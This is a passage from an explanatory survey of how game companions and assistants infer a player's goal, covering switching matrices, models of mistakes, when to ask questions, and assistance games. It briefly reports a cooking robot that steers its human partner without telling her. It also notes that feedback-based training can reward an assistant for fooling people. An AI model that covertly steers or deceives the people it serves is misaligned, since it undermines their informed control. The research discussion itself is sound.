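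Their simplest method, the unigram model, used Bayes' rule in almost the same way as the ghost example, but it estimated the probabilities by counting how often each observation occurred with each goal in the records. Each observation combined an action, a place and a point in the story, and the program multiplied the probabilities of the observations under each goal. An observation that never occurred with a goal would get a probability of zero and rule that goal out permanently, so Mott and colleagues gave unseen observations a small probability. A bigram model also took account of the previous observation, and a Bayesian network treated the action, place and point in the story separately.

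The unigram model predicted the right goal 54.8 per cent of the time, counting every action, against 5 per cent for random guessing. The Bayesian network was right 53.7 per cent of the time and the bigram model 51.5 per cent, so using the order of events did not help here. This may be because a larger model has more probabilities to estimate from the same 20,000 or so records.

For a program that helps the player, when it identifies the goal matters as much as whether it does. The unigram model's last prediction before the player reached the goal was correct in 83.7 per cent of sequences. In those sequences, which averaged 16 actions, its predictions settled on the right goal about halfway through. The Bayesian network's predictions settled slightly earlier, after 44 per cent of the sequence, but this average covers only the 67.2 per cent of sequences where its final prediction was correct.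 A method can appear faster by failing on the hard sequences, because the average then excludes them.

The group later changed its method. In 2011, Ha, Rowe and colleagues used Markov logic networks, which attach learned weights to logical rules. *Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games* (Min, Ha and colleagues, 2014) replaced these with a neural network that needed much less hand-designed input, and reported significantly better results. *Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Min, Mott and colleagues, 2016) improved significantly on both earlier methods with a recurrent network, which processes a player's actions in order and retains information about earlier ones.

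The group also looked for evidence beyond the player's actions. *Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games* (Min, Mott and colleagues, 2017) added data on where players were looking, which improved predictions. *Enhancing Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Games with Natural Language Player Reflections* (Gupta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2022) added what players wrote, using data from 156 students aged 13 and 14. Up to five times during play, the game asked the students what they had learned and what they planned to do next. They wrote 729 answers of about 20 words each.

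One recurrent network processed the student's last 20 actions, with their locations and the goals already reached, and another processed the written answers. Each gave a probability for each of ten goals, and a third, smaller network merged the two sets of probabilities. The best version that used only play was right 54.2 per cent of the time, and the best version that also used written answers, 57.9 per cent. The answers alone gave 44.7 per cent, more than actions alone (37.4) or locations alone (38.7).

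| Study and method | Possible goals | Right, over all actions | Right just before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues, unigram model | 20 | 54.8% | 83.7% |
| Mott and colleagues, Bayesian network | 20 | 53.7% | 67.2% |
| Gupta and colleagues, play only | 10 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Gupta and colleagues, play and written answers | 10 | 57.9% | 47.3% |

The improvement from the written answers is modest. Gupta and colleagues tried 15 combinations of inputs, and the best one used only written answers and locations. Adding actions and past goals lowered accuracy to 56 per cent, so some of the best combination's lead may be due to chance. Even its predictions had usually not settled on the right goal by the time the student reached it.

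The tasks were different, which helps explain why a recurrent network in 2022 did so much worse on the last measure than simple counting in 2006. The earlier players followed instructions, whereas the students went wherever they liked. Kim, Goslen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Model-Based Player Goal Recognition in Open World Digital Games* that players in open worlds often take suboptimal actions, and a detour looks much the same whatever the player's goal.

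The meaning of "goal" had also changed. Gupta and colleagues counted a prediction as right if it named the next milestone the student reached, such as talking to the camp's cook or testing a contaminated sample. They acknowledge that students may reach a milestone without planning to, and may not know it exists until they get there. A student who wanders into the kitchen out of curiosity and talks to the cook is counted as having had that goal. The 57.9 per cent therefore measures how well the program predicted events, and its accuracy about what students wanted could be higher or lower. The 2006 study avoided this problem by assigning goals, but those goals came from the researchers rather than the players.

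### Goals that players invent

All these programs choose from a fixed list of goals. The definition from Nageris and colleagues explicitly requires the goals to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, with the observed agent pursuing exactly one. But players may pursue goals that aren't on the list. A shepherd who is bored with shooting, for example, might decide to pen all three ghosts in one room and keep them alive.

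Suppose she first walks five steps towards A. The program gives "kill A" a probability of 0.99, and the dog runs in to help with a kill she does not want. The calculation doesn't show the mistake, because Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another.

The designer could add "something else" to the list and assume, crudely, that a player with some other goal takes each of three exits equally often. With equal priors for all four entries, the same five steps would still give "kill A" a probability of 0.94, and "something else" would have 0.05. The extra entry is more useful when her moves fit none of the listed goals. If she approached A, B and C in turn, twice, "something else" would reach 0.44, against 0.19 for each ghost. The dog would then have some reason to hold back, but no basis for choosing what to do instead.

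A program can also describe goals by their parts, so that it can put together a goal it has never seen. *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space* (Amado, Aires and colleagues, 2018) did this for picture puzzles such as sliding tiles. Instead of picking a goal from a list, its recurrent network produces 36 yes-or-no values that together encode a picture of the finished puzzle. The researchers built a separate set of test problems from goals absent from the training data. This approach allows new arrangements of the tiles, but a goal still has to be a final picture, so the network cannot represent a goal such as "finish without ever moving the top row".

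Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, allow a much wider range of goals. They asked people to invent single-player games with scoring in a simulated room full of objects. They then wrote each game as a short program that takes a record of play and returns a score. These programs can combine conditions and put them in order, so they can express goals that depend on more than the final position. The shepherd's invented game might award a point when all three ghosts are alive in the same room, and take one away whenever the dog crosses her line of fire. The dog's three reward functions could not express unstated conditions like that second rule.

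Davidson and colleagues also built a system that invents goals. It learns to score how closely a program resembles the games people made, then searches for varied new programs that score well. Human judges could not distinguish the system's games from people's when they came from parts of the program space that also contained human examples. The judges also tended to find higher-scoring games more fun and more human-like.

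The system generates goals but does not infer a particular player's goal from her moves. It could in principle supply a recogniser with candidate goals, and its scores could serve as rough priors. To compute each candidate's likelihood, the recogniser would still need a plan or policy for pursuing it. The dog's program can prepare for its three ghosts before play begins, but this is impossible when the number of possible games is unlimited. A program would have to draw a manageable sample of candidates and work out during play how someone pursuing each one would act.

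A larger set of goals also contains more goals that fit the same moves. "Kill A", "kill A and then B" and "kill A while the dog stays to the south" may all predict the same five steps. Their likelihoods are then equal, so the odds between them after the shepherd's walk are the same as the prior odds.

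## How can it follow a player who changes goals?

A program that assumes one fixed goal reacts slowly when the player changes it. In the earlier example, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2, five steps towards ghost A raised the probability of A to 0.99. If the shepherd then turns round because she sees B blunder into a dead end, each step towards B cancels one step towards A. After five steps the two ghosts are equally likely, and the sixth raises the probability of B to 0.75. If she had first walked twenty steps towards A, it would have taken twenty-one steps towards B to make B more likely. The longer the player has pursued one goal, the longer the dog keeps running to the wrong exit after she changes it.

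The program applies Bayes' rule correctly here, but it wrongly assumes that the shepherd has only ever wanted one ghost. Under that assumption, five steps towards A followed by five towards B must include at least five mistakes, and the program can't tell which steps they are. It needs a model in which her goal can change, so that all ten steps could be deliberate.

### Allowing for a change of mind

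Nguyen and colleagues built such a model into CAPIR, the toolkit that runs the dog. Before play, the toolkit solves each ghost's decision process by value iteration. It gives every arrangement of shepherd, dog and ghost a provisional value, then recalculates the values from one another until they settle. Each process covers only one ghost, so no plan accounts for a position that would trap two at once.

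During play, the program first allows for the possibility that the shepherd has changed her target since the last turn. It uses a switching matrix, a table of the probabilities T(j → i) that a player who was after ghost j is now after ghost i. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues give, the player keeps her target 80 per cent of the time and switches 20 per cent of the time. With three ghosts and an even split, each switch has a probability of 0.1. The predicted belief in ghost i is

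B′(i) = Σ T(j → i) × B(j)

where B(j) is the belief in ghost j after the previous turn and the sum runs over all the ghosts. In this example, the formula reduces to B′ = 0.1 + 0.7B for each ghost, which pulls every belief part of the way back towards one third.

The program then applies Bayes' rule to the shepherd's move, with the predicted beliefs as its priors. The likelihoods come from a noisily rational human model:

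P(a | i, s) ∝ exp(max Q_i(s, a, d))

Here a is the shepherd's move, d is the dog's, and the maximum is over everything the dog could do. The model therefore assumes that the shepherd knows how the dog could best respond and plays her part in that plan, which is a strong assumption for someone new to the level. The formula has no β to set how consistently she chooses, so the size of the reward determines this instead. A bigger reward for a kill widens the gaps between the values, so the program predicts fewer mistakes.

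Finally, the dog takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of B(i) × Q_i(s, a) over the ghosts. Suppose that guarding the exit near A leads to a kill in three turns if she wants A, but in ten turns if she wants B or C. With a discount factor of 0.9, those outcomes are worth 0.73 and 0.35. Waiting at a crossroads leads to a kill in five turns whichever ghost she wants, so waiting is worth 0.59. If the dog's belief in A is 0.88, guarding the exit is worth 0.68, so the dog goes there. If its belief in A is 0.56, guarding the exit is worth only 0.56, so the dog waits at the crossroads.

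All this takes little enough computation to run on every turn. With k targets, the prediction takes about k² multiplications, or nine for three ghosts, and the human model uses the values of at most sixteen joint moves per ghost.

Over the first five steps of the same walk, the dog's belief in A now rises to 0.60, 0.76, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.88. The shepherd's first step towards B cuts it to 0.56 and raises the belief in B to 0.33. After her second, B is ahead, at 0.60 to A's 0.29. The dog changes course four steps sooner than it would under the fixed-goal assumption.

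The drawback is that the program can never be sure of her goal. If she keeps walking towards A, its belief that A is her goal levels off at about 0.885. At that point, the prediction lowers the belief to 0.72, and her next step towards A raises it back to about 0.885.

### Speed against false alarms

A program that reacts quickly to a real change will also react quickly to a slip. The table repeats the calculation with three switching probabilities.

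| Chance per turn of switching to each other ghost | Belief in A after five steps towards A | Highest belief possible | Belief in A after one further step towards B | Steps towards B before B leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | approaches 1 | 0.98 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.885 | 0.56 | 2 |

Under the human model, a shepherd who still wants A steps towards B one time in five, and towards C just as often. Two consecutive steps therefore both lead towards the same wrong ghost 8 per cent of the time. With a switching probability of 0.1, two such steps are enough to make the dog judge the wrong ghost the most likely goal. With 0.01 it takes four in a row, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time, but the dog also takes twice as long to notice a real change of goal.

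*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) gives the best possible rule for the simpler case of two alternatives that swap with a fixed probability H at each step. Under this rule, the odds that an observer carries forward to the next observation can't exceed (1 − H)/H, however strong the past evidence is. That limit is 9 to 1 when H is 0.1 and 99 to 1 when H is 0.01. Glaze and colleagues also found that the conflict between reacting quickly and staying steady eases as each observation provides stronger evidence. A single step in a maze is weak evidence, but if the shepherd stopped to pick up a key that opens only the room where B is hiding, the program could react at once with little risk of a false alarm.

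The right setting depends on how often the player switches. CAPIR assumes an 80 per cent chance that the player keeps her target each turn. Taken literally, this is extreme, because she would keep each target for five turns on average and switch about 60 times in a 300-turn level. The rate is also the same on every turn, although players have reasons to switch at particular moments, such as when a ghost traps itself nearby. The matrix can hold unequal probabilities, which Nguyen and colleagues mention using when the ghosts have to die in a particular order.

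A program could instead estimate the rate of switching from the player's own record, as people seem to do when they watch for changes. In one experiment by Glaze and colleagues, a star appeared on each trial, and people had to judge which of two triangles had produced it. The source switched at a rate that stayed constant within a block of trials but varied between blocks, from 5 to 95 per cent of trials. Participants weren't told the rate, but their choices showed that they adapted to it imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.72 between the true rate and the rate implied by their choices. Since players of *League of Legends* and *Teamfight Tactics* had fairly stable habits of ranging widely or narrowly, it may be worth learning each player's rate of switching in games too, although targets within a level change much faster than styles between matches.

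### How the dog did against a human expert

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPIR with 20 graduate students at their own university, seven of whom rarely played games. Each student played the shepherd in each of five levels twice, once with CAPIR's dog and once with a dog controlled by an expert player from the research team. The order was random, and the students didn't know which dog was which. After each level, they judged which dog had been more useful.

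On the first three levels, CAPIR's dog matched or beat the expert's in more than half of the ratings, and students finished in nearly the same time with either dog. On the fifth and largest level, CAPIR's dog was rated better in fewer than a third of the ratings, but better or "indistinguishable" in more than half. Students took only 4.3 per cent longer with it on that level.

The fourth level, where one path suited a chase after any of the three ghosts, went worse. Students who took that path gave the program almost no evidence of which ghost they were after, so the dog needed several turns to identify the target, whereas the expert closed in sooner. Completion times with CAPIR's dog were longer on this level and varied more. When students took a different route, the dog helped them efficiently and got good ratings.

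Nguyen and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to the dog's starting belief, which was always one third for each ghost. A better starting guess would help, but the switching matrix would gradually weaken it. If the dog began with a belief of 0.8 in the nearest ghost, three steps that fitted all the ghosts equally well would reduce it to 0.49, though that ghost would still be the favourite. The assumption that players switch targets helps the dog notice a change quickly, but it also weakens the dog's earlier beliefs when the player's moves reveal nothing.

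The whole system came close to a skilled human partner on most levels of a small game. It is unclear how much the switching matrix contributed, because no student played with a version of the dog that assumed a fixed target. The students also did not report which ghost they were after on each turn, so it is unknown how many target changes the dog caught, missed or falsely detected.

### Telling a mistake from a switch

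When a shepherd who wanted A takes two steps towards B, she may have changed her target or taken a wrong turning. The dog should go to B if she has changed her target, but it should probably keep guarding the exit near A if she is lost.

Under CAPIR's assumptions, the two explanations are close in probability. The probability that she kept wanting A and slipped twice is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.026. The probability that she switched to B at the first or second step is about 0.038. If each switch has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, two slips become about eight times as likely as a switch. The program's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the switch probability that the designer chose.

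This calculation also treats the two wrong steps as separate slips, although a single misreading of the map could cause both. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who makes mistakes of this kind. She has one fixed goal but thinks only a limited number of moves ahead. She searches for a promising position, follows her partial plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens, and then plans again. A single poor plan can send her a long way in the wrong direction, which the model counts as one error.

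To infer a goal with this model, the program keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit and discards those that don't. It extends a plan only when the player has gone past the end of it, so it doesn't need a complete policy for every goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried this on a puzzle in which a player crosses a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the player wants the blue gem, picks up one key, and then has to turn back for a second that she should have collected earlier. The program at first rates the yellow gem most likely, then switches to the blue one when she turns back, because that fits a player who wanted the blue gem but planned badly. A standard method treats every error as random noise, including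 turning back, so it still gives the yellow gem a high probability afterwards.

Eight people watched ten such recordings and made their own guesses. The program's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, against 0.51 for the standard method. Agreement with human observers doesn't prove that the program was right, but it was also reasonably accurate on recordings of five real people. Three-quarters of the way through each recording, its top guess was correct 79 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks. In the gem puzzle, the program took about three seconds to start up, while the standard method took almost an hour and still failed to produce a usable policy. The program then needed 0.7 seconds per step, which is acceptable in a turn-based game but slow for a dog during a chase.

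How far someone goes before correcting a mistake is a clue to what caused it. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, an observer might think the step was an accident. If they get as far as the bus stop, they more probably forgot the keys when they planned the trip. The paper extends the earlier model to cover both cases and adds a third kind of error, in which the person temporarily confuses the goal with a similar one. For example, someone who means to spell "pear" with lettered blocks might stack "paer", notice, and correct it.

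They showed people recordings of each kind of error, in which the true goal never changed, and compared their guesses about the goal with those of several models. The full model's guesses had the highest overall correlation with people's in both puzzles, at 0.87 and 0.86. Its advantage was clearest where the standard method made large errors. In one recording, a player uses up a key on the first of two doors and can no longer reach the red gem. As soon as the first door opened, the people watching recognised that she wanted the red gem. The standard method's guess shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was the only one she could still reach without a key. A game assistant that made this error would abandon the player's goal just when she needed help with it. But for simple slips, the full model did slightly worse than models that allowed only for such slips.

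People could also infer goals without being able to explain the mistakes. In the block puzzle, they noticed 70 per cent of the mistakes when asked, but correctly identified accidental actions only 20 per cent of the time. A program may therefore not need to diagnose each mistake to find the goal, provided its model of the human allows for several kinds of mistake.

Neither study included a player who really changed her mind. The confused speller in Alanqary and colleagues' model keeps her original goal and returns to it. CAPIR does allow for changes of target, but it treats all mistakes as independent slips. A program that combined the two approaches would have more than one good explanation for the shepherd's two steps towards B, and would often have to wait for later moves to tell which was right. She has probably switched if she carries on after a wrong turning has become obvious, but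 probably hasn't if she stops and comes back, or picks up something that only her old goal requires.

### Which past actions still count?

CAPIR discounts all old evidence at the same rate each turn. That works in a chase, where steps towards one target don't help predict a later hunt for another, but it suits building and crafting less well. A player might chop fruit and switch on a blender to make a smoothie, then decide to make a parfait instead. The chopped fruit is evidence for both goals because both recipes need it, but the blender is evidence only for the smoothie.

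Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, address this problem for a robot that takes turns with a person to cook. The robot has a list of recipes with sample sequences of steps for each. It keeps up to three candidate histories of what the person has done, each containing only past actions that could all belong to the same recipe. It adds every new action to the end of each history. As long as at least one history still fits a recipe, the robot treats the goal as unchanged. When none fits, it infers that the person has switched goals.

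It then ranks the earlier actions by how many of the stored sequences include them. It drops the ones found in the fewest sequences first, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a single recipe. In the smoothie example, it would discard "switch on the blender" before "fetch the fruit".

This test can detect a change late without doing much harm. If the person switches between two recipes that begin the same way, the robot won't notice until she does something that only the new recipe needs, but the same help serves both until then. The person's mistakes are a greater risk, because reaching for the wrong ingredient may fit none of the candidates, and the robot will then take it for a change of goal.

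Unlike CAPIR's dog, the robot also acts to find out what the person wants. CAPIR's expected-value rule compares actions by how well they serve each target, not by whether they make the target clearer. Ghose and colleagues look for "differentiating actions", steps by the person that fit only a few recipes. The robot can't ask for one, but it can do the steps that many recipes share. No step can happen twice, so the person soon has to take a distinctive one. The robot looks three moves ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each point, and prefers actions that would help with many of the recipes still possible. It steers the person without telling her, though each step it takes is also meant to be useful.

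Ghose and colleagues ran the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. A simulated person could start with any recipe and switch to any other, which gives 870 ordered pairs of goals. They used three versions of this person: one who never switched, one who switched once and otherwise acted correctly, and one who switched once and made a mistake on 10 per cent of steps. Without mistakes, a session took 28.7 steps on average.

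Ghose and colleagues' main comparison was with a method from *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018), which they adapted to the kitchen. The method uses the same cycle of prediction and Bayesian update as CAPIR. Jain and Argall designed it for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. They set the total chance of a goal change at each step to 0.1, divided among the other goals.

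When the simulated person never switched recipes, both methods stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through the session. When she did switch, Ghose and colleagues' robot found the new recipe sooner, made its last wrong guess earlier and was right for more of the session. It also needed few extra steps to finish the meal, even when she made mistakes. Two other methods, which try to make people reveal their goals but assume the goals are fixed, did worse after a switch.

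The new method sorts through the person's past actions and also steers her towards revealing ones. The adapted method does neither, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from each. If most of it comes from steering, the gain should be smaller for a game agent that can't steer the player or isn't allowed to. The simulated people also never wanted anything outside the 30 recipes the robot knew.

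The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. One of the researchers acted as the human partner, starting a berry smoothie and then switching to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when she put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, and then brought oatmeal and fruit. With Jain and Argall's method, it didn't catch up until the final step. The researcher made no mistakes, said each action aloud so that the robot could register it, and switched at the same point with both methods. The test shows that the system runs on real hardware, but one session per method, with a partner who knew how the system worked, is little evidence of how it would perform with other people.

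Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a known list of goals with ways of reaching them, distinct actions, and strict turns in which neither partner can wait or repeat an action. A cooperative crafting game could meet most of those conditions. *Collaborative Ghostbuster* could not, because the shepherd steps north dozens of times in a level and each step means something different. Even on a powerful graphics card, the robot took two to five seconds to choose each action.

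### When the list of goals changes

Research on "online dynamic goal recognition" mostly concerns changes in the list of goals that a program has to consider, although the name suggests players who change their minds. In *ODGR*, Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) define a problem in which the program first receives a description of the environment, then a set of candidate goals, and then one or more sequences of observed actions. New sets of goals can arrive later. For each sequence, the program has to name the one goal that best explains it. Under the paper's underlying definition of goal recognition, the person pursues only one goal at a time.

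In one example, a researcher has a day off during a conference. The program first has to work out which town she is heading for, then which attraction there, and then, if she picks a museum, which exhibit. The possible goals change at each stage because she has moved on to a new choice. If she set off for the museum and turned back halfway to go to a café, the program would still have to assign a single goal to the whole walk.

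A similar problem arises in a game when there is a new level or an update adds quests. CAPIR has to solve a new decision process for every new ghost, and methods that learn a policy for each goal have to train again. Shamir and colleagues reduce this computation by first training on a few base goals, then blending their long-run values to approximate the values for a new goal. Base goals that lie in a similar direction to the new one get more weight. In a small grid, this took 1.56 seconds per new goal, compared with 485 seconds for training from scratch. Given four candidate goals and the first tenth of a path, the blended values identified the right goal in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for full training. Those figures come from ten runs in an empty room, and Shamir and colleagues expect blending to fail where values change abruptly, such as across a wall.

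A later benchmark, *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025), uses "dynamic" in the same sense. It gives each program a new set of three to nine goals, then tests it on complete, partial and noisy records of an agent pursuing one of them. No record contains a change of goal, so a program could score perfectly and still leave the dog at the wrong exit when the shepherd turns round. A switching matrix would not help with a new quest, because it only moves belief between goals already on the list.

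## What should an agent do while it is unsure of the goal?

While the dog can't tell which ghost the shepherd wants, it can commit to the most likely one, do something that would help with any of them, ask her, or wait to learn more from her moves. Timing matters in each case. *MindZero* (2026) tests helpers in a grid world where a person is putting together two blocks of particular colours. A helper that works out the colours late has little left to help with, and one that commits too early to the wrong colours can incur a large penalty when it has to change course.

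### When is a question worth asking?

In the earlier example, guarding the right exit was worth 0.73, guarding a wrong one 0.35, and waiting at the crossroads 0.59. Suppose the dog can also bark to ask for the target, and the shepherd answers by pointing. *Collaborative Ghostbuster* has no such action, but the calculation shows when it would be useful.

If the question and answer take one turn, the dog then goes to the right exit and the kill comes after four turns instead of three, so it is worth 0.66. Each further turn of delay multiplies that value by 0.9.

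| What the dog does | Value if each ghost is equally likely | Value if A has a probability of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Guards the exit near A | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Stands at the crossroads | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Asks, with a delay of one turn | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Asks, with a delay of two turns | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Asks, with a delay of three turns | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the ghosts are equally likely, a quick question is the best option. A two-turn question is only as good as the crossroads, and a three-turn question is worse. Without the crossroads, asking would be better than guessing as long as it took fewer than five turns. Once the dog believes the probability of A is above about 0.81, guarding the exit near A is better than even the quickest question.

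Asking a question in the middle of a chase may annoy the player as well as cause a delay. If the designer counts that annoyance as a loss of more than about 0.07, the crossroads is better than a one-turn question. Unreliable answers do less damage in this example. If the shepherd points at random one time in ten, the dog still goes to the right exit 93 per cent of the time, and asking is worth 0.63.

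A question can reduce the dog's uncertainty and still be useless. If A and B are both behind the same exit, learning which one she wants doesn't change where the dog should stand. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, therefore judge a question by how much the answer should improve the result of the agent's next action. Their assistant, REVOIR, uses language models to simulate the answers a user might give and works out what it would do after each one. The value of asking is then

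V(ask) = E[V(act after the answer)] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

where E is the average over the intents that the assistant considers possible. It asks only if this is higher than the value of acting at once. In a test with ambiguous questions, two versions that asked in order to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied about as many of the user's hidden preferences as an assistant that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

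Asking is also less useful when the player can easily correct a mistake. Suppose a building assistant is 70 per cent sure that a wall should be brick. If it places a brick and is wrong, the player spends one action breaking it, so she would spend 0.3 actions on average correcting its guess. Answering a question would take her at least one. If a wrong guess would instead lose her twenty turns, she would lose six on average, and a question that took two turns would be well worth asking.

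REVOIR adapts to this difference. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct the assistant after it had acted, REVOIR asked fewer questions. It also needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, than any other method tested. Language models played all the users, so these tests can't measure how much an interruption bothers a person.

### Planning over future beliefs

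CAPIR's rule can't account for the value of the information a question brings, because it calculates long-run values as if the dog will know the target from the next turn on. Asking a question that gets an answer therefore scores no higher than standing still for a turn.

*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012) describes a planner for game sidekicks that also accounts for how its actions will change its own beliefs, so it can weigh the benefit of asking a question or of waiting while the human's moves reveal the target. The researchers used it to build a sidekick for a cooperative pursuit game and compared it with methods that ignore future changes in belief. *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (Macindoe, 2013) explains this kind of planning in detail and tests it in three games.

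The agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which it can't see the whole state. The hidden part includes the human's target. Solving a POMDP exactly is impractical for all but tiny games, so Macindoe uses an existing search algorithm, POMCP, which approximates the solution by simulating many games.

For each simulated game, the planner draws a target at random according to its current belief. It then tries an action, uses the human model to choose the human's response, and records what the sidekick would see. The results go into a tree whose branches are possible histories of actions and observations. At each point in the tree, the planner first tries every action once. After that, it picks the action a with the highest value of

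V(h, a) + c × √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

V(h, a) is the average result so far of taking action a after history h. N(h) is the number of simulated games that have reached that history, and N(h, a) is the number of those that continued with a. The second term is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much the planner explores. When a simulated game leaves the tree, the sidekick acts partly at random until the game ends or reaches a limit. After all the simulations, the planner returns to the real game, takes the action with the best average result, and updates its belief with what it observes.

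Questions gain value in this tree because different answers lead to different branches. In the simulations, heading off the red robber works best after the answer "red", and heading off the blue one works best after "blue". The average for asking includes the results of both branches. Waiting gains value in the same way, because the human's next move also leads to different branches.

In *Cops and Robbers*, one of the test games, the human and the sidekick are police officers who have to corner a robber together in a maze with some one-way doors. A sidekick that guesses the wrong target may go through one of these doors and get stuck on the far side while the robber gets away. It can ask which robber the human is after, but asking and hearing the answer take two steps. Macindoe used a simulated human who picked one robber, never changed targets, and walked towards it by the shortest route.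 One time in ten, this partner instead acted at random or gave a random answer.

Simpler ways of letting the sidekick ask questions had mixed results. A sidekick that looked only one step ahead in its beliefs could stand at a one-way door asking forever, because going through would be terrible if it had guessed the wrong robber and the answers never made it certain enough to risk it. Another sidekick asked whenever it was too unsure which action was best. On a map with a one-way door on either side, it asked on its first turn and then took the best path almost every time. On a different map, it wasted steps asking about a target that the human's next moves would have revealed anyway.

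Macindoe then compared three versions of the POMCP sidekick with one that used CAPIR's rule. Each played 100 games on each of five maps. The version that could ask questions caught robbers fastest overall, and on four of the maps it asked within its first four actions. But the version that couldn't ask was only slightly slower on most maps. Both versions had a human model that closely matched the simulated partner.

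The third version also couldn't ask questions, and its human model, like CAPIR's, expected a mostly competent partner who coordinates with the sidekick. It behaved much like the CAPIR sidekick on most maps but did far worse on one, where it misread the human's first moves, went through a one-way door and got stuck. In this game, an accurate human model seems to have mattered more than either deeper planning or asking questions. A real player would be harder to model than a partner whose rules Macindoe wrote himself.

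On two levels of *Collaborative Ghostbuster*, the new planner and CAPIR's rule needed similar numbers of steps. The dog couldn't ask questions on those levels, and it could easily walk back from a mistake. The new planner averaged 6 seconds per move on one level and 13 on the other, while CAPIR's rule took less than 20 milliseconds.

In *Hidden Gold*, the third game, two pirates search several marked spots for treasure and can shout "Yarr!" when they find something. The sidekick is unsure of both its partner's plan and the location of the gold. The planner clearly beat a hand-written search rule on one of the four maps, where choosing the wrong spot first meant a long walk back, and did about as well as the rule on the other three. Macindoe acknowledges that he did no extensive user studies, so his results show how the sidekicks work with simulated partners.

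### Assistance games

The dog's problem is an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Fern and colleagues, who called such problems "hidden-goal MDPs", and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called them "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016.

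An assistance game has a set of states, a set of actions for each partner, and transition probabilities, as in the decision processes described earlier. It also has reward parameters θ, which encode the goal. In the ghost maze, θ could be the name of the target ghost. The game draws θ and the starting state at random, and only the human sees θ. On turn t, the human takes action aₜ, the assistant takes action bₜ, and both receive the same reward, R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ).

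The human's policy, π_H, depends on the current state and on θ. The assistant's policy, π_R, can depend only on the history of states and actions, because θ is hidden from it. Their joint return is

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ) ]

The sum runs over the turns of the game, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible goals and chance events. If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's best response is the policy that maximizes J. Finding it means solving a POMDP, so the planning methods that Macindoe used can apply.

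In an assistance game, the assistant earns reward for serving the human's real goal rather than its own guess at that goal, so it has a reason to find out what the goal is. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to earn good ratings from people and so can reward it for fooling them. In an assistance game, fooling the human brings no reward unless it also serves her goal. But the designer still has to supply a model of how the human acts, and an assistant trained with the wrong model may misread a real player.

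The meaning of a player's action depends on what the player would have done with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the assistant's belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it observes. In its example, a person is building one of two Tetris shapes and can usually add the next block either to the side or on top.

Suppose both shapes need a block at the side and only one needs a block on top. A player who ignores the assistant might add the side block first whichever shape she wants, so that move is weak evidence of her goal. A player who wants to be clear would start with the top block if her shape needs it, so if she starts with the side block, she probably wants the other shape.

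Partners may also learn to understand each other over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study pairs in which the human sees something the assistant can't, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. They compare the pair's reward with what the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight.

Their first pair of algorithms guarantees that, over T rounds, the partners' shortfall from about 63 per cent of that best total grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/T^(1/4). If the partners share a string of random numbers, this rate improves to roughly 1/T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be a tenth without the shared numbers and a hundredth with them. However, the algorithms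 prescribe how the human learns as well as how the assistant does, and a game designer can't expect a player to follow them.

### Helping with a house the assistant can't see

Most earlier experiments on assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10^400, based on the building game *Minecraft*. A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 spaces. Each can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Only the human sees the plan of a house. The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some out of training for the tests.

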